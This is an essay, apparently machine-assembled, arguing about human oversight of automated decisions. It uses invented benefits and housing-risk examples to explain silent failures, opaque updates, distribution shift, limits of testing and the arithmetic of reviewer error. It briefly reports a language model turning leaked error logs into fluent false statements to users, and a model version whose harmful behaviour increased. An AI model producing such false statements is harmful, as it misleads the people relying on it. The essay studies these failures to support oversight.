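# Technical Failures in AI Systems and the Case for Human Oversight of Automated Decisions

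## The argument and its terms

Human oversight of automated decisions means giving particular people the job of watching what a computer system decides and stepping in when it goes wrong. Public agencies use such systems to assess benefit claims and to judge which children may be in danger. Hospitals use them to read scans, lenders use them to approve loans, and carmakers use them to make cars steer and brake. Some systems rely on machine learning and others on hand-written rules. All of them sometimes fail for technical reasons, such as a bug, an update with unforeseen effects, or a case unlike any the designers anticipated. People who want humans to stay in charge often point to these failures.

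In an invented example, a couple with two children receive a monthly housing payment available only to families with children. Every night the benefits agency's computer imports a file from the population registry. One night the registry changes the file's layout without telling the agency, and the field for the number of children arrives empty. The agency's program stores the blank as a zero, classifies the couple as ineligible, stops the payment and prints a letter. No error message appears, because zero is a valid number of children.

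An automated decision is a decision about a person, or a physical action, that software makes or largely determines through its recommendation. Stopping the payment was one, and would still have been one if a clerk had approved it with a click, along with sixty others that hour. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, uses a slightly narrower definition. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) does not class systems that only recommend as automated decision-making, but advises organisations to presume automation wherever their staff rely heavily on the recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the score.

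The stop was also a technical failure, a wrong output or action that results from a software fault, an update or an unfamiliar input. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong state it produces inside the system, and a failure is the moment when the service departs from what it should be. The software fault here (a defect in code, configuration or data handling that can make a system produce wrong results) is the line that turns a blank into a zero. It may have been in the program for years before a blank triggered it. The error is the zero in the family's record, and the failure is the missing money. Many errors never lead to a failure, which is why it matters whether anyone checks the record before the letter goes out.

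Two other terms describe causes. An opaque update is a change to a model, its instructions or its surrounding software whose effects the people relying on the system cannot see or predict. The registry's new file layout was an opaque update. The registry could undo it by a rollback, which means returning to the earlier version, but only if someone knew about the change. An unfamiliar input is a case unlike those for which the makers designed, trained or tested the system, such as a child who spends alternate weeks with each parent when the form allows only one address.

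### Failures that raise no alarm

The invented case is awkward because it is a silent failure, which produces a plausible output and no error message. Programmers make this mistake in real systems. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), an experience report on software for spotting AI-generated images, describes components that returned a score of 0.0 whenever they could not decode a picture, although 0.0 was also a legitimate score. Nine of the eleven defects in the report recorded a breakdown as a normal-looking value. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents a variant in language models. In four incidents in one working system, error logs, stale alerts or similar leftover text leaked into the model's input, and the model turned it into fluent, false statements to the user, including news of software releases that did not exist.

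Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model identified some failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Newer models failed much less often on a sample of the same queries, but most of their failures still drew no reaction. A failure also counts as "invisible" if the user noticed it and left without comment, and abrupt departures were the most common pattern, so 79% is not the share of failures that people missed. The figure does show that an organisation learns little about failures by waiting for complaints.

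Two kinds of check might have helped the family. In case review, a person checks individual decisions before or soon after they take effect. In system monitoring, people watch totals, trends and complaints across many decisions. A clerk doing case review would see a file for a childless couple and have no reason to suspect an error unless she noticed last year's record. If she then reinstated the payment, that would be an override, meaning a reviewer's decision to depart from what the system recommended or did. An analyst watching the totals would spot the error more easily, because children would have disappeared from several thousand families' records on the same night.

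Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. Here, the clerk, the agency, the registry and the company that wrote the import program could each blame another.

### The argument in four premises

The case for human oversight that starts from technical failure runs roughly as follows.

1. Automated systems will sometimes fail in ways that testing missed (the failure premise).
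2. In some settings the harm is grave or hard to undo (the harm premise).
3. People can notice and correct enough of these failures in time (the correction premise).
4. Someone must answer for the outcome (the accountability premise).

So in those settings, people should oversee the system, with the power to stop it and put its mistakes right.

The failure premise is empirical and hard to deny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Its summary adds that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a system behaves the same way twice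 or copes with small changes in its input. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence about a system holds only for the configuration tested and expires when the model, the data or the connected tools change. The benefits program could have passed every test its makers ran in the spring.

The argument for human oversight requires that a person can prevent more harm by catching some of a machine's failures than they cause through their own mistakes. This can be true even when the machine is better than people overall, as it often is. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

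The harm premise depends on facts, such as how long the family goes without money and whether back pay arrives before an eviction, and on the moral judgment that the result is grave. That judgment is not difficult in this case. The premise mainly limits the argument to decisions that can cause grave harm, since a bad film recommendation gives little reason to hire a reviewer.

Most of the dispute is about the correction premise. The premise is empirical, except that the word "enough" depends on a judgment about how many missed errors are tolerable. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, break it into four conditions. An overseer needs causal power (an action that changes the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and what would avert it), self-control, and fitting intentions. For the clerk this means a working override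 button, a screen that shows the field was blank rather than zero, some attention left after the two-hundredth file, and a wish to get the case right that outweighs her quota. Any one of these can fail on its own. The EDPS lists assumptions it considers flawed, including that operators know what to do, that they have the authority to do it, and that the system will hand over unusual cases by itself. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that the organisation installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check its work. Sterz and colleagues consider the research mixed, since some studies do record operators catching the machine's errors.

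If the correction premise is false in some setting, the failure and harm premises still hold, but they become reasons to repair the software, narrow its use or withdraw it. A reviewer who catches few errors can even make things worse, because an organisation that relies on human checks may test its software less thoroughly, as the EDPS warns.

The accountability premise is moral. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the practical case, in which people serve as a fallback when the system malfunctions. The ethical case is that oversight secures accountability and preserves human judgment in decisions about people's lives. If reviewers catch nothing, the accountability premise is not quite enough to support the argument alone, because moral responsibility typically has a causal condition and a knowledge condition, as *Don't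 blame me* (2026) explains. In its experiment on a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. Sterz and colleagues go further and treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility. A clerk who could not have known that the field was blank therefore cannot fairly take the blame for it. The premise does support requiring some body, most obviously the agency, to answer for the decision, but that requirement could be met without a clerk.

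### Technical failure and its neighbours

Many automated decisions are wrong without any technical failure. Bias, meaning systematically worse treatment of one group, can come from a system that works exactly as its makers trained it to. Deliberate misuse involves someone who intends harm, and Avižienis and colleagues also class malicious faults separately. Software can apply an unlawful or unjust rule without error. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The complaint was mainly about what Ofqual had chosen to compute.

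The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A rollback fixes a bad update but not a bad law. Reviewers told to apply a rule have no authority to override it, so their failure to stop an unlawful scheme is weak evidence about whether they could catch a blank field.

Real cases often fit more than one category, though. If the registry's blanks occur mostly in the records of families who arrived from abroad, the fault has a discriminatory effect. Suppose the law also requires the agency to ask before it stops a payment, and managers had switched that step off to save money. One stopped payment then involves a software fault, a discriminatory effect and an unlawful policy, and which of them an investigator calls the cause depends partly on the investigator's terms of reference. The engineering definition doesn't settle the question either, because Avižienis and colleagues say a system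 also fails when it meets a specification that described its function inadequately. Pan and colleagues give an example in which no single part seems to break. A maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent definition of human oversight, written after a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. "Deliberate" means that somebody assigned the job and trained the person for it, so a colleague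 who happens to spot a mistake doesn't count. Oversight succeeds when it makes harm less frequent and less severe.

They divide the work into at least three layers, with examples from radiology. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a particular patient. In systemic oversight, a designer monitors the tool across many scans and retrains it when its performance drifts. In compliance oversight, a hospital's compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts, for instance by ordering retraining after reports from patients. Case review is mostly real-time oversight, and system monitoring is mostly systemic oversight.

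Sterz and colleagues define human oversight more narrowly, excluding the monitoring of system performance, and the EDPS confines its analysis to real-time supervision. The wider definition seems better for technical failures. The empty field was nearly invisible in a single file but obvious in the nightly totals, and a narrower definition would leave out the person reading those totals, who was the most likely to catch the problem.

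Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of success, each more demanding than the last. Handover means that people take control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In the benefits case, the program would pass a file with a blank to the clerk instead of deciding it. Error detection means that people identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them, so the clerk would have to find the false zero herself. Synergy means that the clerk and the program together do better than either would alone, which requires her to correct the wrong stops and leave the right ones in place.

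### Trusting too much and too little

Synergy is hard because a reviewer can err in two directions. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe its two usual forms. Silent failures make both more likely. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a clerk never opens a file because nothing flagged it. In an error of commission, the user acts on bad guidance, as when a clerk reads "no children", sees a school-meals application in the same folder and still approves the stop.

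Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice in favour of human judgment even when the advice is better. Dietvorst and colleagues named it after running five studies in which people forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done on their course. Participants then chose whether a statistical model or a human forecaster would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers suggest that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake. This is a problem for oversight because a reviewer's job is to catch errors, and each error she catches may make her trust the next correct output less.

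The harm can be just as great. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. They also note that correcting one tendency need not produce the other, and a well-calibrated reviewer shows neither.

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and automation bias lowers it. The false override rate is the share of right outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones, and algorithm aversion raises it. Either rate is nearly useless without the other. For example, a clerk who reinstated every stopped payment would have a perfect detection rate but would also reinstate every payment that was correctly stopped.

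### What different kinds of evidence can show

Given a detection rate and a false override rate, we can calculate how much a check would catch, but theory cannot supply the rates. Developers' incident reports are good evidence for the failure premise and for the causes of failures, but not for their frequency. Pan and colleagues use such reports only to classify causes, because they seldom record how many times the system ran without trouble. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of breakdowns in the infrastructure that serves language models, argues that silent failures are under-represented in post-mortems because most organisations cannot detect them. Official inquiries and accident investigations can establish how serious the harm was, who knew what, and how much time anyone had to act. But they usually open after something has gone badly wrong, so they over-sample the occasions when oversight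 failed and miss routine corrections, such as a clerk reinstating a payment. Field studies of working reviewers bear most directly on the correction premise, though researchers often cannot tell which of the system's outputs were wrong. Experimenters can measure both rates because they plant the errors themselves, but their participants know they are in a study and that no family's rent depends on their decisions. For the accountability premise, evidence can show whether a particular reviewer had the knowledge and power to be answerable, but the claim that somebody ought to answer needs a defence from ethics and law.

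## How faults, updates and unfamiliar inputs lead to wrong decisions

Suppose a city council wants to reach tenants who are about to lose their homes. Its program (invented, like all the council's troubles below) counts each tenant's missed rent payments and computes a score:

z = −1 + 0.5 × missed payments

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the score z into a risk between 0 and 1. If the risk exceeds 50%, a debt adviser visits the tenant. A tenant with four missed payments has z = 1 and a risk of 73%, so she gets a visit.

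### Software faults

The program counts missed payments by querying the rent database. One night the database is busy and the query fails. The programmer did not want one bad record to halt a run of 10,000, so the code catches the error and returns 0. With zero missed payments, z is −1 and the calculated risk is 27%, so the tenant drops off the list.

As with the stopped housing payment, the zero looks valid and triggers no warning. The tenant does not complain, since she never expected a visit. If the code had returned an error, the run would have stopped, an engineer would have spent part of a morning on it, and the visit would have come a day late. *FailureAtlas* draws the same contrast for language-model services. Crashes and rejected requests are unpleasant but manageable, because alerts report them and engineers have a routine for diagnosing and repairing them. A silent failure, however,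 returns the normal "OK" code and passes every health check.

Corrupted inputs are common in large systems. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes machine-learning pipelines at Meta that draw on tens of thousands of input features. At almost any time, some of these features are corrupt because of engineering bugs elsewhere. For example, a broken logging mechanism in an app can turn features into blanks or −1 until someone repairs it. Often this does no harm, since a model can usually tolerate the loss of an unimportant feature. But Meta retrains its models every few hours or days, often before engineers can fix a bug, so the next model learns from the corrupt data. The data held back to check the new model probably contain the same corruption, so the model passes. When engineers fix the bug, performance can slip again because the model has adapted to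 the broken feature.

Meta's engineers had tried an alarm that went off when the share of filled-in values in a feature fell by more than 30%, but it produced so many false alarms that they silenced it. The alarm would also have missed the council's fault, because a zero counts as a filled-in value. Shankar's team then built a method that compares a summary of each day's data with summaries of many earlier days. On Instagram data, its alarms were on average 2.1 times as precise as those of an existing method.

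Two programs can each work correctly and still cause a fault when used together. Engineers often write one program to prepare historical data for training and another to prepare live data, and the two may process the data differently. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) calls the result "training-serving skew". Suppose the council's training code counted missed payments over 24 months, but its live code counts them over 12. If a tenant has missed four payments, two of them more than a year ago, the live code counts only two, which gives z = 0 and a risk of exactly 50%. That does not exceed the cut-off, so nobody visits her. Each program would pass its own tests. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023), which pools the experience of more than 4,700 practitioners, reports that such mismatches are common and that many teams lack the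 means to detect them. A fault in live data also gave child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, wrong risk scores.

Numerical and configuration errors can be just as hard to notice, and AI companies have had them too. A counter that stores days in arrears in a single byte can hold only the values 0 to 255, so a debt 260 days old wraps round and appears as 4 days old. If someone types 50 as the cut-off where the program expects 0.5, the list of visits comes out empty because no risk exceeds 1, and the council notices by Monday. A cut-off of 0.65 would be worse, because the list would look normal but omit every tenant with exactly three missed payments, whose risk is 62%.

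### Better models that make new mistakes

The council now replaces its model with a more accurate one. On 10,000 past cases, the old model was right 90% of the time and the new one 92%, so errors fall from 1,000 to 800. The new model corrects 500 of the old errors but gets 300 cases wrong that the old model got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,700 | 300 |
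| Old model wrong | 500 | 500 |

The average alone would not reveal the 300. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) points out that a two-point gain could equally come from a large improvement on a few items and no change on the rest.

If nobody checked the model's output, replacing 500 old errors with 300 new ones would be an improvement, at least if all errors were equally serious. But the council has an adviser who reviews the list. Over two years she has learned that the old model makes mistakes about self-employed tenants, whose income is irregular, so she checks only their files. Suppose all 1,000 old errors are in that group and she corrects 80% of them, leaving 200. After the update, 500 of the old errors remain, and she misses 100 of them. She also misses all 300 new errors, because they involve salaried tenants, whose files she does not open. The council now makes 400 wrong decisions instead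 of 200, even though the model's own errors have fallen from 1,000 to 800.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), the workshop version of *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a system's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95% but makes mistakes about these patients, so the doctor may trust predictions that are now wrong.

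In one experiment, online workers played a game in which they judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, and accepting bad advice cost 16. Players could also have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Always accepting Marvin's advice would break even on average, so players could profit only by learning where it failed, for instance on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. When the update only narrowed the existing errors (to small blue squares, say), players did better. When it introduced new errors, they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn the pattern again.

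The game probably understates how long such a disruption would last, because players saw the result of every decision immediately, while the council's adviser may wait a year to find out whether a tenant lost her home. But the researchers designed the task so that players could not develop expertise, and an experienced adviser might spot something odd in a file even when she trusts the model.

Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score, the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. For the council, it is 8,700 out of 9,000, or 97%. They then trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, giving the old one in each pair 200 examples and the new one 5,000. Every new classifier performed better overall, yet the compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. A 25-fold increase in data is a bigger change than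 most updates, so these scores may be unusually low.

Developers can discourage new errors by adding a penalty for them during training. In the researchers' tests, this achieved some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could reduce performance substantially. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in classifiers that gain new categories with each update. Its method protects performance on the old categories, but the model may learn the new ones less well.

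Such regressions are harder to measure in language models because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, therefore put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the success rate fell by a statistically significant amount of at least 20 percentage points. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three tests, by 2.3 points in general knowledge, 7.3 in mathematics and 1.9 in following instructions. But GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 5.0%, 6.0% and 8.3% of the questions in those tests, respectively. Xu and Wu had chosen tests on which the models' scores could still rise or fall, so these shares would presumably be smaller on easy material.

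The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the instruction-following score by 3.9 points, but by only 0.04 points when the marking allowed for differences in formatting. A person reading the answers might not mind the formatting, but the update can still cause a software fault. For example, a program written to read a bare number may store a blank if the number is wrapped in asterisks.

Reviewers could check only the cases where an update introduces errors if those cases could be identified in advance. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested smaller models whose weights are public and found no warning signal that worked across all tasks and updates. In one comparison, Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 on a multiple-choice test but incorrectly answered 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had got right. Some of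 those new errors were due to chance, since each model answered each question only once and the errors were concentrated where the old model had been unsure. The best warning signal on multiple-choice questions was low confidence in the new model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 to 0.85 on only the questions the old model had got right. In live use nobody knows which questions those are, and without that knowledge the signal scored about 0.6.

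The council's adviser at least knows that there is a new model, but people who rely on a hosted AI service may not. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers change model weights, safety policies and serving software while the service's address stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that hidden instructions, filters, search components and the rules for routing requests between models can change too. Of the nine providers they examined, only two published a central list showing which dated version each general model name currently stood for, and none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in service was the one in its safety documents. Their term "silent update" is narrower than "opaque update" because it covers only changes that the provider does not disclose.

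Updates can change a model's behaviour substantially. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends automatic checks that block an update until it meets the customer's own standards. These checks work only if the customer can stay on the old version, and only five of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample documented a version name that lets customers do so.

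### Unfamiliar inputs

The world can also change while the software stays the same. A model learns from examples, each with an input x and a right answer y. Distribution shift means live cases follow a different probability distribution from the training examples, or p_train(x, y) ≠ p_live(x, y). *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common types. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not, as when more students move into the council's flats. In semantic shift, cases of an entirely new kind appear.

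A shift in the data can look like a software fault. If the average number of missed payments suddenly drops, either tenants are paying more reliably or the query is failing. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, found that separating the two causes generally gave better estimates of a model's current performance. Checking predictions against the correct answers would settle the question, but those answers often arrive late or never. If the model flags a tenant as likely to lose her home, and she keeps it after an adviser visits, the council cannot tell whether the visit helped or the model was wrong.

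Suppose that tenants in one building have withheld rent for 20 months because the lift is dangerous, and have paid the money into a solicitor's account. The council's model was trained on tenants with between zero and six missed payments, but its score, z, rises in a straight line with the number of missed payments, even beyond that range. At six missed payments, z = 2 and the predicted risk is 88%. At 20, z = 9 and the predicted risk is 99.99%. The model therefore gives the rent strikers a higher risk than anyone in its training data, although they have the rent and are in little danger of losing their homes through debt.

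Many neural networks are highly confident about inputs that are far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a linear formula in each. Moving far enough in any direction leads to a region that extends forever. In that region, each category's score changes at a steady rate with distance, so the fastest-rising score pulls away from the others and the network's confidence in that category approaches 100%. The proof needs only a weak condition, roughly that no two categories have identical slopes. A rule that sends low-confidence cases to a person will never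 catch these inputs.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a remedy by adding an extra category, in effect "none of these", whose score exceeds the others far from the training data.

An unfamiliar input can closely resemble the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard detector, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training images, scored 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Detectors that use the model's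 confidence have a different weakness. Confidence reflects how strongly the model favours one known category over the others, so it may be high for an input that belongs to none of them, and low enough to trigger a false alarm for an ordinary but ambiguous picture. In medicine, according to *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, a tumour classifier will occasionally give a confident diagnosis for a type of tumour absent from its training data.

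Li and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the whole approach, with no simple fix. The experimental results are more mixed. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images, and most did much worse when the foreign object did not resemble what the model was looking at. On photographs of reddish skin lesions, for example, one common method was much better at spotting red ink than black ink. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks and found that a network's accuracy did not reliably predict how well detectors work on it, so choosing the most accurate model does not help much. The lung-cancer system in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* did far better. It caught 92% of the slides outside its scope, and nine in ten of its flags were correct, though the researchers had assembled that set of slides themselves.

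*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic test, because it studied a model already in use that outlines the liver on CT scans. In scans from 400 patients, expert readers judged 13 outlines to be failures. Three detectors based on the model's own confidence caught 2, 4 and 7 of them. The best detector, which measured how much the outlines from five versions of the model disagreed, caught all 13 and also flagged about 46 good outlines. Most of its flags were false alarms, but a radiologist would have had to check only about 59 scans instead of 400. That is a good result, although 13 failures are very few. Setting the alarm threshold took another 400 scans that an expert had already graded, and the researchers warn that updating the model may mean repeating that work.

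### Why testing misses these failures

Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for n gives roughly 3/p. By this result, known as the rule of three, n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the council needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure during testing raises the number to about 47,000. With 10,000 tenants to assess each night, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still produce about one wrong decision a night.

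Tests of AI systems are often too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight collections of prompts for testing whether language models produce harmful output. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 prompts, but the largest collection had only 2,100. A model that fails at that rate would pass one of the smaller collections, which had 313 prompts, 73% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026).

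These numbers are also valid only if the trials are independent and resemble live cases. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that robot trials may share an operator or a set-up, and that the statistical bound does not show that a robot will perform as well when conditions differ from those in the trials. Suppose the council ran 30,000 trials without a failure, but 1% of its live cases are of a kind missing from the trials, and the model gets half of those wrong. The live failure rate is then 1 in 200, fifty times the rate the trials seemed to rule out.

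*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured such a shift in a system that sorts users' requests and declines those it cannot categorize. When 30% of requests were outside its scope, a far higher share than in the data used to set it up, its accuracy on accepted requests fell to 75%. Recalculating the settings brought accuracy back to 94%, but the system then accepted fewer than half of all requests.

Even 30,000 trials would not reveal the council's false zero if the testers read the rent records from a saved file, because a saved file never times out. An engineer who thought of cutting the database connection would find the fault in one trial. Targeted tests like that are much more efficient than random ones, but they require someone to think of the failure first.

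### The same mistake in every case

Suppose the query fails every night between 2:00 and 2:10, while a backup runs, and 600 tenants' records load in those ten minutes. If 90 of those tenants have missed three or more payments, all 90 lose their visit every night. Thirty clerks counting payments by hand would also make mistakes, quite possibly more, but the mistakes would vary from clerk to clerk, and some would put people on the list who did not need a visit. If one clerk overlooked a tenant in March, a different clerk would have a fair chance of catching her in April, whereas the program would leave her off the list again, and running it a second time as a check would give the same result.

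The difference matters even when the software is more accurate than the clerks. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan. A scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation, but if they all adopt it, their failures coincide, and society can end up worse off than with less precise, independent judges.

Buying a second model from another company may help less than expected, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often in these cases, even when they came from different companies. The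 researchers also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions.

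*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models can look more alike than they are because they get the same hard questions wrong. People do that too, and clerks who had the same training may share a blind spot. Software and people therefore differ in degree, except where a single program handles every case. That program repeats its error exactly, which also makes the fault easier to spot in the nightly totals, and correcting one line of code will put all 90 tenants back on the list.

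## What a human check can catch in theory

Suppose the benefits agency's program stops 10,000 housing payments a year, and a clerk checks each stop before the letter goes out. A share f of the stops is wrong (the failure rate). The clerk reverses a share d of the wrong ones (the detection rate), but she also reverses a share a of the right ones by mistake (the false override rate). After her review, the share of decisions that are wrong is

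f(1 − d) + (1 − f)a

The first term is the wrong stops she misses, and the second is the right stops she spoils.

Suppose a program makes 10,000 stops, and a clerk who reviews them corrects 60% of the wrong ones but mistakenly reverses 1% of the right ones. If 2% of the stops are wrong, she corrects 120 of the 200 wrong stops and reverses 98 of the 9,800 right ones, so her review reduces mistakes from 200 to 178. If the agency improves the program until only 0.5% are wrong, she corrects 30 of the 50 wrong stops and reverses about 100 of the 9,950 right ones, so her review increases mistakes from 50 to about 120. Her accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second she has far fewer wrong stops to correct and about as many right ones to reverse by mistake.

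Review reduces the number of mistakes only if the clerk corrects more than she spoils, which means fd > (1 − f)a. Solving for f gives the break-even point:

f = a / (a + d)

For this clerk it is 1/61, or about 1.6%. If the program is wrong less often than that, her review adds mistakes.

This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but a wrong stop can leave a family without a home, while a wrong reinstatement may cost the agency one month's payment. If missing a wrong stop is k times as bad as reversing a correct one, the break-even point becomes a / (a + kd). With k = 5, it falls to 0.33%, and the clerk is worth having even at f = 0.5%. In a fraud unit, where a false override might release money to a thief, k could be one fifth, and the break-even point would rise to 7.7%.

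Review also takes time. At three minutes a case, 10,000 cases take 500 hours, about a third of a working year. When f is 2%, the clerk removes a net 22 mistakes, each taking nearly 23 hours of work. Three minutes may be too low an estimate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites an American state where experienced caseworkers spent just under five minutes checking only the income in a food-benefit case. Broader checks took about seven and a half minutes, which would mean 1,250 hours for the agency's 10,000 cases.

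### How readily the reviewer steps in

So far d and a have been fixed, but a reviewer can raise d by accepting a higher a. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which treats a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones separately from her readiness to intervene. A clerk who reverses a stop on slight suspicion has a high d and a high a. If she waits for strong evidence, both fall.

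*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold for reversing a stop. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the clerk should reverse a stop only when the evidence in the file is more than (1 − f)/f times as likely to appear with a wrong stop as with a right one, where f is the share of stops that are wrong. The threshold is 49 when f is 2% and 199 when f is 0.5%.

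The standard model assumes that the strength of evidence follows one bell curve for right stops and another of the same width for wrong ones. Under that assumption, our clerk could leave about 142 mistakes instead of 178 at f = 2%, and 43 instead of 120 at f = 0.5%, just by choosing the best threshold. So review need not add mistakes when failures are rare. But to do this at f = 0.5%, she would have to let 39 of the 50 wrong stops through. If the harm to those 39 families matters much more than a few wrong reinstatements, she should override more readily and accept the extra false overrides.

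People seem to raise their threshold for reporting errors when errors are rare, whether or not they should. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. When researchers made the target rarer and changed nothing else, miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%. The searchers could still tell targets from other objects about as well as before, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. In some tasks the effect appeared only when people received feedback on their accuracy, so it may be weaker for a clerk who seldom learns how a case turned out.

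The rates also depend on the system under review. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) found that reviewers wrongly accepted more pairs of faces when a particular algorithm had selected them. An agency that measures its clerks' performance on one program therefore cannot assume the same rates after it switches programs.

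### What the reviewer can see

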